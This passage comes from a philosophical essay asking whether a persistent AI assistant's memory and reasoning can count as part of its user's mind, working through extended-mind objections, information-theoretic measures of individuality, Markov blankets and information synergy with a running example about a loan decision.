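The assistant might still be part of her mind for some other reason. To rule that out, Adams and Aizawa offer an account of what makes a process cognitive. They say it must involve content that doesn't come from social agreement. A thought about a tree is about a tree without anyone having agreed that it is, unlike a white flag, which means surrender by convention. The process must also work in the particular ways that psychologists find in, for example, human memory. Adams and Aizawa think the evidence shows such processes only in brains.

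In 2010, Adams and Aizawa argued that computers and phones handle information differently from brains, because the devices couldn't process language or recognise faces in varying conditions. AI has weakened that evidence. Language models may well work differently from brains, but a lack of ability no longer shows it. An assistant also fits the requirement that content not come from convention better than a notebook does. Ruth's notes get their meaning from the conventions of English, but nobody ever agreed on what the numbers inside a language model should mean. Adams and Aizawa doubt that brain states get their content by convention because people can't pick out the individual states to assign meanings to them, and much the same is true of the model's states.

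In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that a pencil needn't think to be part of something that does. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think either, yet nobody concludes that it isn't part of the monkey's mind. Even if some property made certain things eligible to be parts of minds, one would still have to say whose mind an eligible thing belongs to, and Clark can't see what could settle that except some kind of coupling.

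Clark doesn't think the pencil example undermines his view, but he agrees that not every kind of coupling makes an object part of a person's mind. He and Chalmers proposed the trust-and-glue conditions to identify the kind that does. If those conditions are faulty, as the endorsement dilemma suggests, the objection regains its force until someone supplies better ones.

Rupert's objection in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), which doesn't depend on anyone having committed a fallacy, is that embedded cognition already explains what needs explaining. Suppose a man wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. He could compare what he sees with a detailed mental picture of his friend, but a quick scan for signs of life is enough. A psychologist who ignored the room would misdescribe what goes on in his head, yet the room isn't part of his thinking.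 Likewise, nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Rupert says researchers should keep the more conservative view, embedded cognition, where it and extended cognition explain the same facts.

Embedded cognition can explain everything Ruth did in October. That is a good reason for a psychologist not to count the assistant as part of her mind, but a weaker one for anyone deciding how others should treat her. Conservatism is a rule for choosing between scientific theories, and the theory that requires the least change to psychology may not be the best guide to what counts as harming a person.

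### Changing the part and changing the whole

Neither side accepts the other's account of what cognition is, so in 2012 the philosopher David Kaplan proposed a test that doesn't depend on any such account. The test, called mutual manipulability, comes from Carl Craver's work on how biologists identify the parts of a mechanism. Experimenters change the candidate part to see whether the whole activity changes, then change the activity to see whether the part changes.

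*Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (Gillett, Whyte and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the criterion with a 1995 experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. When given the task, participants typically looked at the pattern once before picking up a block and again before placing it. When they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, they took about three times as long. The eye movements meet the criterion because setting the task changed them and restricting them changed how people performed the task. Gravity doesn't meet it, because gravity can affect the copying but starting to copy doesn't change gravity.

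*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, a one-page research proposal, applies the test to AI. Experimenters would alter a model's memory, context or fine-tuning and see whether a person's reasoning changed. They would also alter the person's goals or prompts and see whether the model's outputs and internal states changed. Ruth's assistant would very probably pass, because editing the note changed her decision, and the lender's letter changed what the assistant retrieved by giving her a decision to make.

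Ruth's sister Miriam would pass this test too. Suppose the two of them discuss the loan. If someone gives Miriam the wrong figure for the fee, Ruth's decision may change, and if someone gives Ruth a new worry, Miriam's thinking may change. By this reasoning, each sister would be part of the other's mind, which nobody would accept. Krickel gives a simpler case in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* (2020). Tiredness makes people sleep and sleep makes them less tired, but neither is part of the other.

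Krickel proposes restoring a condition from Craver's original version, that the candidate must already be part of the activity in the sense of taking place within it. Gillett and colleagues, who include Kaplan, agree that Kaplan should not have left this condition out. They also adopt a revised test, in which experimenters trigger the activity at its starting point and check whether the candidate lies on the causal path to the result. This avoids having to explain how anyone could change a whole activity without directly changing its parts. In Ruth's case, the path runs from the lender's letter to her signature and includes the note. It also includes Miriam if Ruth rang her first.

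So we have to decide which activity the test applies to. If it is the conversation, both sisters are unsurprisingly components. If it is Ruth's own deciding, we have to know whether that takes place partly in Miriam, or partly in a data centre, which was the original question. Krickel replies that taking place within an activity is only a necessary condition, so assuming it leaves the question open, while denying it would rule out the extended mind. That's fair, but it means the test is better at excluding components than at identifying them.

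Krickel also worries that the test lets in too much of the body. Participants' arm movements pass because participants have to move the blocks, but nobody thinks this shows that the mind extends into the arms. She would therefore count only what remains a component however the experimenter measures the ability. Participants could have called out the positions instead, so their arm movements don't count. Ruth's keyboard doesn't count either, since she could have spoken to the assistant. The note and Miriam both count, because they remain components whether Ruth types, speaks or signs.

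Another response is that causation and constitution don't exclude each other. Michael Kirchhoff argues in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* (2017) that, in the right circumstances, continuous two-way causation is a form of constitution. But a lively conversation also involves this kind of causation. If the sisters' conversation makes a single system, that system is made up of both sisters, so it isn't the same thing as Ruth.

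### Where the mind would stop

The cognitive bloat objection, in its general form, is that contributing to someone's thinking can't be enough to make something part of their mind. If it were, Ruth's mind would include not only her assistant but also the search engine she uses every day, which gives her results at once that she mostly believes. It would also include the data centre her assistant needs in order to answer, and the training data that shaped everything it says about loans. Few people would accept that her mind includes a building she has never seen and a great deal of text by strangers.

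In Rupert's version, Otto can always call telephone directory assistance, gets a number easily and never doubts it. By the first three trust-and-glue conditions, he already believes the number of everyone listed. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, sees a dilemma here for arguments from parity, because they depend on how finely one describes what a process does. If memory is anything that stores and returns information, the directory counts as memory, but if it must store information the way human memory does, Otto's notebook may not count.

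Defenders therefore need a rule that limits what counts as part of a person's mind. Requiring past endorsement excludes the phone numbers, because Otto never accepted them. Rupert thinks it would be arbitrary to demand conscious acceptance only for beliefs stored outside the organism. The rule also gives special status to what happens inside the organism, and the extended mind thesis was supposed to deny that status.

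Clark has suggested that the resource must be tailored to the person. Rupert objects that a king could order his subjects to compile a telephone directory for his personal use, and he surely wouldn't come to believe the numbers that way. Requiring the person to have caused the entries wouldn't help much, because a single keystroke can create an enormous database. A persistent assistant raises a similar problem, since a user can turn on memory once and let the notes pile up for years.

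*Mind my extended mind* (2023), a post on a Cardiff University blog, instead requires an ongoing, two-way interaction between the person and the artefact while she carries out the task. This excludes her desk and the lamp above it. Gillett and colleagues propose mutual manipulability for the same purpose. Their test excludes the training data, because nothing Ruth asks will change them. But the data centre's power supply passes, because it has to deliver more when the processors work on her question, and cutting it off ends the answer. The blood supply to her brain would pass in the same way, so the test doesn't distinguish the parts that do the thinking from those that keep them running.

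Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher propose a stricter rule in *Cognitive Spread*. They hold that cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for its "semantic activity", roughly what it means and represents. Perhaps Ruth does this when she treats a mistake in her notes as her own and corrects it. She is unlikely to feel the same about a mistake in a search result.

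| Stopping rule | Memory store | Search engine | Data centre | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past endorsement | Entries she once accepted | Only what she has already accepted | No | No |
| Personal tailoring | Yes, though the provider does much of it | Slightly, if results are personalised | No | No |
| Ongoing two-way interaction | Yes, while she uses it | During a long search | Only the software she deals with | No |
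| Mutual manipulability | Yes | During a search | Yes, even the power supply | No |
| Responsibility of the whole system | If she answers for its errors | Probably not | No | No |

All five rules exclude the training data, and all of them can include at least part of the memory store. Bloat is therefore less of a problem for the claim that Ruth's notes are part of her than for the looser claim that whatever helps her think is part of her. The search engine is a borderline case, but a defender could accept that a search in progress is part of Ruth's thinking without crediting her with beliefs about everything it might find. The objection does show that the parity principle isn't enough by itself. None of these rules follows from it, and philosophers add them largely to avoid absurd results.

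Hvorecký and Miłkowski, in *Theoretical virtues of cognitive extension*, think the deeper problem is that the parts of an extended mind keep changing. Psychologists want to generalise across tasks, so they look for something that stays the same across them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of cognitive science, kept the basic structure they studied so small that Simon even left out memory, because learning changes it. On the embedded view, the organism is what stays the same. If a woman's mind includes a notebook at breakfast, a navigation app in the car and a spreadsheet at work, it is unclear what the psychologist should generalise about. A persistent assistant is a better candidate for a constant than any of these tools, since it accompanies its user through all three settings. But it is less constant than it looks, because the provider can replace the underlying model.

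### An assistant with aims of its own

Unlike a notebook, which has no aims, an assistant that makes plans, turns down requests and works towards goals looks more like another agent. One might think that no agent can be part of another agent's mind. If so, improvements in an assistant's reasoning would weaken the case for counting it as part of its user.

Clark and Chalmers would reject the assumption about agents, since they allow that a trusted partner or secretary can be part of someone's extended mind. This is known as socially extended cognition. If Miriam remembered all of Ruth's financial decisions and Ruth relied on her as Otto relies on his notebook, Ruth's belief that the fee was too high would be partly in Miriam's head.

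Clowes and colleagues argue that a rule against changing part of a person's mind without her consent is incompatible with everyone's right to revise her own beliefs. If Miriam's belief about the fee is part of Ruth's mind, Miriam changes part of Ruth's mind when she decides that the fee was reasonable after all. The rule would forbid her to do this without Ruth's consent, although freedom of thought surely includes the freedom to reconsider. Clowes and colleagues add that the rule might work if all the external parts of people's minds were artefacts.

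An assistant may count as an artefact for this purpose. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that users' sense of meeting a lasting companion is an illusion. Each step in a conversation is a separate processing event, and ten exchanges might run on ten copies of a model in ten data centres, connected only by the transcript. If he is right, there is no lasting second agent, and the worry about Miriam doesn't arise.

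Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the opposite view. They locate the assistant's mind in the conversation, where the user and the model each keep track of what the other seems to think, so it doesn't matter how many copies take part. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom something has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour more efficiently than lower-level descriptions do. When two friends play Dungeons & Dragons as a queen and a bard, there are only two minds, because the friends' own beliefs and aims predict what their characters will do. Keeling and Street find no such unified player behind an assistant, so they attribute the beliefs to the character itself. They call their case plausible but not proven, and take no position on whether such characters are conscious.

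Even if they are right, the objection about Miriam doesn't easily apply to an assistant. Miriam changes her own opinion and has a right to. An assistant's goals usually change because the provider has retrained it, and a company's interest in retraining its product isn't freedom of thought. A rule against changing parts of Ruth's mind would restrict the provider. It would wrong the assistant only if the assistant had a moral claim to its own opinions, and having beliefs in Dennett's sense doesn't establish that it does.

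Goals set by training raise a different problem. Ruth didn't choose her assistant's dispositions, such as how cautious to be about debt. She didn't choose the ones her upbringing gave her either, but her parents can't change those overnight, whereas the provider can change the assistant's for its own reasons while she goes on relying on it. This seems to me the strongest reason for treating delegated reasoning as someone else's contribution. It is a much weaker reason for treating a stored note that way, because a note has no goals.

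Distributed cognition offers a middle position. Edwin Hutchins, who studied how a team navigates a large ship, describes the crew and their instruments as one cognitive system without making any sailor part of another. Hvorecký and Miłkowski note that this approach can accept the same causal account as the embedded and extended views. Ruth and her assistant could be such a system, especially when the assistant works for hours on a task she has set. That would be a problem for Ruth, because damage to the system wouldn't automatically be damage to her.

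### One model and millions of users

Otto had his notebook to himself. The fact that Ruth shares her model with strangers suggests a simple argument:

1. A part of one person's mind can't also be part of anyone else's.
2. The model that works out Ruth's answers does the same for millions of other people, on whom it has an equal claim.
3. So the model isn't part of Ruth's mind.

Clowes and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a part of a mind must belong to only one person. They discuss a system, described by Paul Smart, that tells its users about works of art by drawing on DBpedia, a machine-readable version of Wikipedia. If several people relied on it heavily enough, the same database could be part of all their minds. Clowes and colleagues call such a resource part of the "cognitive commons". The idea is coherent, since one thing can be part of several others, as a shared wall is part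 of two houses.

But when a resource is shared, counting it as part of someone's mind gives that person fewer rights over it. The philosopher Orestis Palermos has proposed that only the person whose mind a resource extends should have access to its contents. Applying this rule to DBpedia would achieve nothing, because anyone can read the public version. Closing it off would also make it less reliable, since errors get fixed when many people can see them. Nor could any user sensibly claim a veto over edits. If the model is part of Ruth's mind only in the way DBpedia might be, she can't expect to control it. In one way she has less control than Wikipedia's readers, who can correct an article, because only the provider can change the model.

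A better reply separates the model's parameters from the calculations it does with them. Millions of people share the parameters, but the model does the calculation that combines Ruth's question with her notes for her. Similarly, two pupils who learned long division from the same textbook each do their own sums. So the model's calculation about the loan could be part of Ruth's thinking while it lasts, even though the parameters aren't hers.

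This leads to the view that only the personal layer, meaning the memory store and settings, is part of the user. In the foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the mind*, Chalmers similarly says that parts of his phone have become parts of him. There are good reasons for this view. Each user has a separate store, its contents matter mainly to her, and it lasts. Birch observes that successive answers may come from different data centres, which counts against a lasting companion. The memory can still last, because its text is available wherever the next answer is produced.

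Suppose, as a test of this view, that Ruth moves her notes to another company's assistant. Any competent model would interpret "Loan declined, early-repayment fee too high" the same way, so her outside memory would seem to survive the move. Now suppose that the new model treats financial notes more than six months old as out of date and ignores them. Every note and setting is as she left it, but when she asks about the loan in October, the assistant doesn't mention the fee. The view that only the personal layer is hers can't be quite right, because it implies that nothing of hers has changed. A surgeon who left every memory trace in Ruth's brain intact but stopped her from recalling any of them would still have interfered with her memory.

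The view can still hold if the personal layer includes a dependable way of reading the notes but not any particular model. Ruth would then have a claim on how a model handles her notes, but not on the model itself. I think this is the most defensible version, and it fits the earlier distinction between notes, which can be standing beliefs, and reasoning, which is at most a process she takes part in.

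It still needs a careful definition of "personal". Ruth's notes can be stored separately from everyone else's without their contents being hers in the relevant sense. The provider's software wrote them, including inferences she never accepted, and the provider chose the default settings. Rupert's king also had his own directory. The personal layer could also be inside the model. If a provider fine-tuned a copy on each user's conversations, some of the information now in Ruth's notes would be spread through the parameters, and nobody could give her that information without also giving her the parameters.

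## Measuring whether a user and an assistant form one system

Both the stopping rules and the idea of a personal layer require someone to judge what belongs to Ruth. Some researchers prefer to calculate it, by recording or simulating how the states of a person and a machine change over time and testing whether the two behave as one system or two.

### Information carried from the past into the future

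Biologists also disagree about where one individual ends and the next begins. Most worker ants never reproduce, and a virus can't copy itself without the machinery of the cell it infects, so neither reproduction nor a self-contained body is a reliable sign of an individual. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) defines an individual as a group of parts that carries information about itself from its past into its future. Under this definition, individuality is a matter of degree, one individual can contain others, and technological systems may qualify as well as living ones.

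The analyst begins by choosing some variables as the system and treating the rest as its environment. Let $S_n$ be the state of the system at step $n$, $E_n$ the state of the environment at the same step, and $S_{n+1}$ the system's next state. As before, $I$ is the number of bits that one variable tells you about another, and whatever follows the bar is already known. Krakauer and colleagues define three main measures:

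$$A^* = I(S_{n+1}; S_n) \qquad A = I(S_{n+1}; S_n \mid E_n) \qquad nC = I(S_{n+1}; E_n \mid S_n)$$

Organismal individuality, $A^*$, is how much information the system's present state gives about its next state. Colonial individuality, $A$, is how much it gives when the environment is already known. Environmental determination, $nC$, is how much information the environment gives about the system's next state when the system's present state is already known. A further measure, $NTIC$, equals $A^* - A$. It is positive when the system already contains information about its environment, and negative when the system's next state depends on a combination of its present state and the environment that neither reveals alone.

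For example, the system could be one yes-or-no entry in Ruth's memory store, and the environment one yes-or-no fact about the lender. Each is equally likely to be yes or no, and the two are unrelated except where noted in the table.

| What happens to the entry at each step | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ | $NTIC$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays as it is | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It copies the fact, which changes at random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
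| It stays as it is and already matches the fact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It flips if the fact is "yes" and otherwise stays | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

An entry that only copies the latest news has no individuality on either measure, because it keeps nothing of its own. When the entry already matches the fact, either one is enough to predict what comes next, and $A^*$ and $A$ disagree because one formula credits the entry and the other credits the fact. For the flipping entry, the two measures disagree in the opposite direction. Krakauer and colleagues find the same pattern in their example of two coupled units with two states each. As they strengthen such joint effects, organismal individuality tends to give way to colonial individuality.

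Krakauer and colleagues suggest finding where an individual ends by moving variables from the environment into the system and checking whether the measures rise. One could start with Ruth, add her memory store and then add the model. But $A^*$ and $A$ never fall when the system grows. Adding a stranger's light switch to Ruth raises $A^*$, because the switch is usually in the same position as it was a minute ago. The measures therefore also have the problem of cognitive bloat. The researchers acknowledge that their measures can't locate exact boundaries without some penalty for size, and they leave open what the penalty should be.

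*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter criterion for groups of species. A group is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything makes the prediction worse. This criterion would exclude the light switch only if the score penalised useless additions, and $A^*$ doesn't penalise them.

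### Two bits that change places

Even when a measure corrects well for size, its result can depend on how often the analyst observes the system. Suppose Ruth and her assistant each hold one of two yes-or-no decisions and swap them every Monday. The decisions never change, are unrelated, and are each equally likely to be yes or no. The analyst can compare this week with next week or with the week after.

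| Bits of information | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| What Ruth holds now, about what she will hold | 0 | 1 |
| What the assistant holds now, about what it will hold | 0 | 1 |
| What the pair holds now, about what the pair will hold | 2 | 2 |
| What the pair adds to its parts' self-prediction | 2 | 0 |

Two observers watch the same Ruth and the same assistant, one weekly and one fortnightly. The weekly observer finds that neither party alone carries any information about itself forward, while the pair carries all of it, so the two look like halves of one individual. The fortnightly observer finds two self-sufficient individuals who happen to be near each other. If Ruth is the system and the assistant is her environment, $nC$ is one bit for the weekly observer and zero for the fortnightly one, so she seems completely driven by her assistant to the first and completely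 independent of it to the second.

The result also depends on the formula. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a score that subtracts the information each part gives about the future of the whole, rather than about its own future. Ruth's decision gives one bit of information about what the pair will hold next week, because the assistant will then be holding it. The assistant's decision gives the other bit. If the whole is the pair's joint state, the pair scores zero at both intervals, and the weekly observer no longer finds a perfect individual.

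Krakauer and colleagues call the choice of time scale "instrumentally critical" and hope that the search for individuals will show which scales matter. It is hard to see which scale would suit Ruth's case. An exchange with her assistant takes seconds, but the note about the fee matters only after seven months. An observer who compared consecutive days all summer would see a note that hardly ever changed and had no visible effect on her.

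Intervening on a system is also more informative than observing it, as the mutual manipulability test assumes. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, proves that two systems can have identical histories and still contain different individuals. The paper proposes changing a region of the system and seeing where the change ends up. A region transmits to a later region if a short program can locate the later region and if, for at least three-quarters of the possible changes, the later region's contents reveal the change to within a few bits. If the later region reveals almost nothing about the change, the two are separate. This test can distinguish exact copies, which comparing their contents cannot do. For example, editing one of two identical backups of Ruth's memory store doesn't change the other.

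Doubrovinski works this out for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule, so applying it to people is speculative. But suppose Ruth and her assistant swapped two long documents every week instead of two bits. A change to one document would travel with it from Ruth to the assistant and back, and would never reach the other document. The method would then seem to identify the documents as two individuals that trade places each week, even though information can persist without being a person or part of one.

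### A simulated user and chatbot

In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) ask whether repeated use could merge a person and a chatbot into one individual in Krakauer and colleagues' sense. In their opening story, a woman who needs to know something about her surroundings can find out for herself or ask a machine, which is easier but less likely to give her a good answer. The machine can't perceive her surroundings, so it learns about them only through her prompts. As it learns, its guesses become more plausible to her. She gets out of practice at finding things out herself, which makes it harder, so she asks the machine more often.

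Eventually she relies on the machine for daily tasks and adapts her prompts to get better answers, which gives it still more information. Hu-Bolz and Stovold say the two have then become one individual. They also call the relationship parasitic, because the machine gains information while the woman loses her ability to deal with the world directly.

In their simulation, three variables take the value 0 or 1. The user's state $s$ is whether she knows the task well, the machine's state $m$ is whether its underlying model is a strong one, and the environment's state $e$ is whether the surroundings are complex. In each round the user sends a prompt $r$, and the machine returns a reply $o$ that depends on $m$ and $r$. Chance then decides the next states. For the user, the probability of knowing the task well in the next round is

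$$P(s^{t+1} = 1) = \sigma\big(\omega_0 + \omega_e e^t + \omega_s s^t + (\omega_a + \gamma_s s^t)\, o^t\big)$$

where $t$ numbers the rounds and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The constant $\omega_0$ sets the starting level. The other weights set how much her next state depends on what she knows already ($\omega_s$), on the reply ($\omega_a$), on the environment ($\omega_e$), and on knowledge and reply together ($\gamma_s$). Similar formulas make the environment's next state depend on itself and the user, and the machine's on itself and the prompt. Information about the environment can therefore reach the machine only through the user, as in the story.

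Hu-Bolz and Stovold describe this as a stochastic game with three players, that is, a game played over many rounds in which each move affects both the immediate payoff and the situation in the next round. The user's payoff is

$$v^t = \alpha\, u(s^t, r^t) - o^t$$

where $u$ is her satisfaction, $\alpha$ is how much it counts, and $o^t$ here stands for the effort of taking in the reply. She tries to maximise her payoffs over the whole interaction, with later rounds counting for less. She does so by Q-learning, which means that she tries different prompts, keeps a running estimate of how well each works in each state, and increasingly chooses the better ones. But the equations give payoffs only to the user. The machine and the environment just follow their probabilities, so this is closer to one person learning to handle a changeable world than to a game between three players.

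Hu-Bolz and Stovold average their results over 50 runs. In a simplified version, where the machine and the environment change at random, entropy (the uncertainty about the joint state of user and machine) falls as the user settles on prompts that work. Doubling the reward makes her settle sooner and stop exploring, which they compare to a chatbot user accepting the first answer that seems good enough. If the user starts with a false belief about a strong machine, uncertainty rises for a while as she unlearns it.

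The evidence for merging comes mainly from the full version. Hu-Bolz and Stovold compare loose coupling with three kinds of tight coupling, including one to a stable machine that influences the user strongly but changes slowly. With the stable machine, entropy falls while the mutual information between user and machine stays high, which they interpret as the two acting as a cohesive unit. This run is hard to interpret because the published settings appear to give the "stable" machine the strongest response to prompts of any configuration.

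A larger problem is that Krakauer and colleagues' theory doesn't measure mutual information between user and machine. If a coin toss each morning set both the user's state and the machine's, the two would always match and so share one bit, but the pair would carry nothing from one day to the next and its $A^*$ would be zero. Two locked diaries in different cities share no information, yet together they preserve everything written in them. Hu-Bolz and Stovold don't report $A^*$, $A$ or $nC$ for the pair. They also define a version of mutual information between the next states of user and machine when all three current states are known. In their equations, only the prompt, which affects both, can then still link the two. That quantity shows how one prompt moves user and machine together, but not what the pair preserves.

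In the parasite run, Hu-Bolz and Stovold set the machine's influence on the user close to zero and its influence on itself high. The user's entropy stays high while the machine's falls, and the information shared between the two peaks early and then drops. They also calculate transfer entropy, which is how much one party's past improves a prediction of the other's next state that already uses the other's own past. Transfer entropy is high from user to machine and low from machine to user, and they call this asymmetry parasitic behaviour.

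With one step of history, transfer entropy has the same formula as $nC$, so the simulation comes close to the theory here. But the low figure means that the user is nearly independent of the machine, so the two have hardly merged. The machine in the story was a parasite because the user lost an ability. In the simulation she loses nothing, and the machine only picks up information from her, as a thermometer does from a room. The asymmetry also follows fairly directly from the weights that Hu-Bolz and Stovold chose.

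The entropies and information flows were measured in a simulation, with no real person or chatbot involved. Hu-Bolz and Stovold say they haven't calibrated it on real data and plan user studies to do so. Those studies would be hard because a provider's logs record prompts, replies and notes but not what the user knows between sessions. The simulation does make the worry about dependence more precise. Testing for dependence would mean tracking whether a user's ability to manage without the assistant declines as the assistant's information about her grows.

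### Markov blankets around the mind

Markov blankets seem to provide a way to draw a boundary without a penalty for size. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2021), in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, start from the common-sense idea that perception and action mark the edges of the mind. Chalmers himself regards this idea as the most serious challenge to the extended mind. *The Markov Blanketed Mind* quotes his version: "what precedes perception and what follows action is not truly mental." Ruth reads her assistant's answer on a screen, so the note the answer is based on comes before perception and seems to lie outside her mind.

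The philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses Markov blankets to support a similar conclusion, that the mind stops where the brain does. According to *Multiscale integration*, he argues that a blanket surrounds the brain, and that the brain's internal states have to infer everything outside the blanket from the signals that get through.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein reply that blankets are nested. A cell has one, and so does the body that contains it. Ruth's brain may have a blanket, and Ruth and her assistant together may have a larger one, which the lender's letter enters and the signed agreement leaves. Reading the note is perception relative to the smaller blanket, but relative to the larger one it is a flow of information within the system, which is how Clark and Chalmers described Otto reading his notebook. On this proposal, the boundary of the mind exists at several scales and sometimes includes objects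 outside the body. Clark similarly argues in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the boundary is neither unique nor fixed.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein think their criteria avoid assuming an answer to the extended mind debate, but Facchin thinks that using Markov blankets to settle the debate is circular. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that philosophers have confused two kinds of blanket, which would explain the circularity Facchin describes. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is part of a statistical model and shows which variables a researcher can ignore when predicting a given variable. A "Friston blanket", named after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and the world. The mathematics supports Pearl blankets, but getting from them to Friston blankets requires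 further assumptions.

Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer can make neurons in the patient's spine fire and the leg kick, but so can a command from the patient's own brain. In Pearl's sense, a variable's blanket includes its direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. The hammer and the command can both cause the neurons to fire, so the hammer belongs to the command's blanket. This makes statistical sense because, if you know that the neurons fired, learning that the hammer struck makes it less likely that the patient meant to kick. But nobody would say that the hammer in the doctor's hand is part of the patient's boundary.

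Bruineberg and colleagues add that a modeller has to choose which variable is internal before looking for a blanket, and that the blanket moves if the modeller describes the situation in finer detail. In the knee-jerk case, for example, the modeller could add the tendon and the muscle between the hammer and the neurons. In Ruth's case, a modeller who uses a single variable, "what Ruth has on record", for both her memory and her notes can't draw a blanket that separates them. With a variable for each, the modeller can put the notes inside or outside the blanket.

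Aguilera and Buckley (2022) point out that the idea of a Markov blanket comes from networks without loops, while living things and their surroundings constantly affect each other. They conclude that such systems have true blankets only in special cases. A user and an assistant also affect each other over two years of conversation, so the same problem applies to them.

One can answer Bruineberg and colleagues that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to supply a single boundary, and that a model's extra assumptions needn't be arbitrary. This is a reasonable defence of the science, since a neurologist and an epidemiologist can draw different lines around the same patient and both be right for their purposes. But it means that the mathematics alone can't settle Ruth's case. There may be one boundary around her brain, another around her and her assistant, and a third around her, her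 assistant and her bank, and nothing in the statistics makes the second one the boundary of her mind. If the purpose is to say what counts as interfering with Ruth, people have to choose the boundary for moral reasons, and they can then measure how much crosses it.

### What only the two together contribute

Information decomposition sets boundaries aside and divides up the credit for a result. Let $H$ be what the human contributes, $A$ what the AI contributes (not the measure $A$ from earlier), and $Y$ the outcome. Riedl and Rosas split the information that the two carry about the outcome into four parts:

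$$I(H, A; Y) = Un(H) + Un(A) + Red(H, A; Y) + Syn(H, A; Y)$$

Unique information, $Un$, is available from only one party. Redundant information, $Red$, is available from either party alone, and synergistic information, $Syn$, is available only from both together.

Suppose Ruth signs a loan only if her own judgement and her assistant's both favour it, and each favours half of all loans, independently of the other. The uncertainty about whether she signs is then 0.81 bits. Knowing either judgement alone removes 0.31 bits of it, and knowing both removes all of it. This information divides into redundancy, synergy and the unique information in each judgement. Standard information theory gives only three equations for these four parts, so the analyst has to add a definition. A common one sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual contributions, which gives 0.31 bits of redundancy,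 no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas also describe a measure that counts only what one could disclose about the outcome without revealing anything about either judgement alone. For this kind of case, that measure gives 0.31 bits of synergy. The amount of synergy therefore depends partly on the definition, although it is above zero under both.

Riedl and Rosas reinterpret a study of real users by Riedl and Ben Weidmann, who tested people on questions with and without AI help and estimated their ability to work alone separately from their ability to work with the AI. The two abilities were distinct. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, by 0.80 on the statistical model's scale (interval 0.59 to 1.01), so they probably weren't just copying its answers. They went from a wrong answer to a right one on 17–19% of the easiest questions and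 on 31–38% of the hardest, where their own knowledge could overlap least with what the AI offered. Riedl and Rosas argue that neither party alone, nor the overlap between them, can explain all of the improvement, so some of it must be synergy. The original study also estimated the decomposition directly and found positive synergy.

Skill at working out what others are thinking predicted how well people did with the AI but not how well they did alone. For people with none of this skill, the estimated benefit of the AI was about zero, though with a wide margin of error. People also appeared to adapt to the AI without it adapting to them, though an assistant with two years of notes on its user might adapt.

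The argument by elimination has a gap, because an AI that gets a question wrong may still supply a correct step towards the answer, and a user who finishes the reasoning would then owe part of her success to the AI alone. The direct estimate makes this less worrying. How Riedl and Rosas treat knowledge that the AI draws out of the user matters more for Ruth. Suppose her assistant had asked in October, "Wasn't there a problem with a fee?", and she had suddenly remembered it. They would count the result as synergy by definition, because the information affected the outcome only through the interaction. That is a sensible way to assess teamwork, but the extended mind debate depends on whether the information was in Ruth's head all along, as in this version, or only in the note, as in the original story.

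Synergy is also common between parties that nobody would call one mind. In another of Riedl's experiments, groups of ten AI agents tried to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. They couldn't see each other's guesses and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. The groups showed synergy, and they did better when their members both shared a goal and played different roles. *Information synergy maximizes the growth rate of heterogeneous groups* defines synergy as the predictive power that a group gains when its members pool what they know, which assumes that the members are separate. Two bank clerks who must each enter half of a code to open a safe open it together, but they still have separate minds. So even strong evidence that Ruth and her assistant achieve things together that neither could achieve alone wouldn't show that the assistant is part of her.

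A lack of synergy also wouldn't show that a user and an assistant are not one system. Otto's notebook alone records which street the museum is on, so that information is unique to the notebook and the synergy is zero. A test based on synergy would therefore reject the example that Clark and Chalmers used to introduce the extended mind.

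## How boundary-based safety criteria change if the assistant is inside the user

Anyone who writes a rule against crossing people's boundaries has to decide whether Ruth's assistant is inside or outside hers, even though no measure settles the question. Andrew Critch's 2022 definition of a boundary works with either choice, so one can apply the same rule both ways and compare what it would forbid.

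### Critch's definition

Critch starts from the complete state of the world at each moment and sorts its features into four groups. He calls the interior, $V$, the "viscera". The environment, $E$, is everything outside the system. The boundary between them has an active part, $A$, that the interior mostly controls, and a passive part, $P$, that the environment mostly controls. For a person, $A$ is roughly her actions and $P$ her perceptions. Every feature belongs to exactly one group, but a group needn't occupy a single region of space, so a file in a data centre can be in someone's interior.

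Infiltration and exfiltration measure how far a real system departs from a perfect boundary, where all influence would come in through $P$ and go out through $A$:

$$\text{Infil} = \operatorname{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfil} = \operatorname{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

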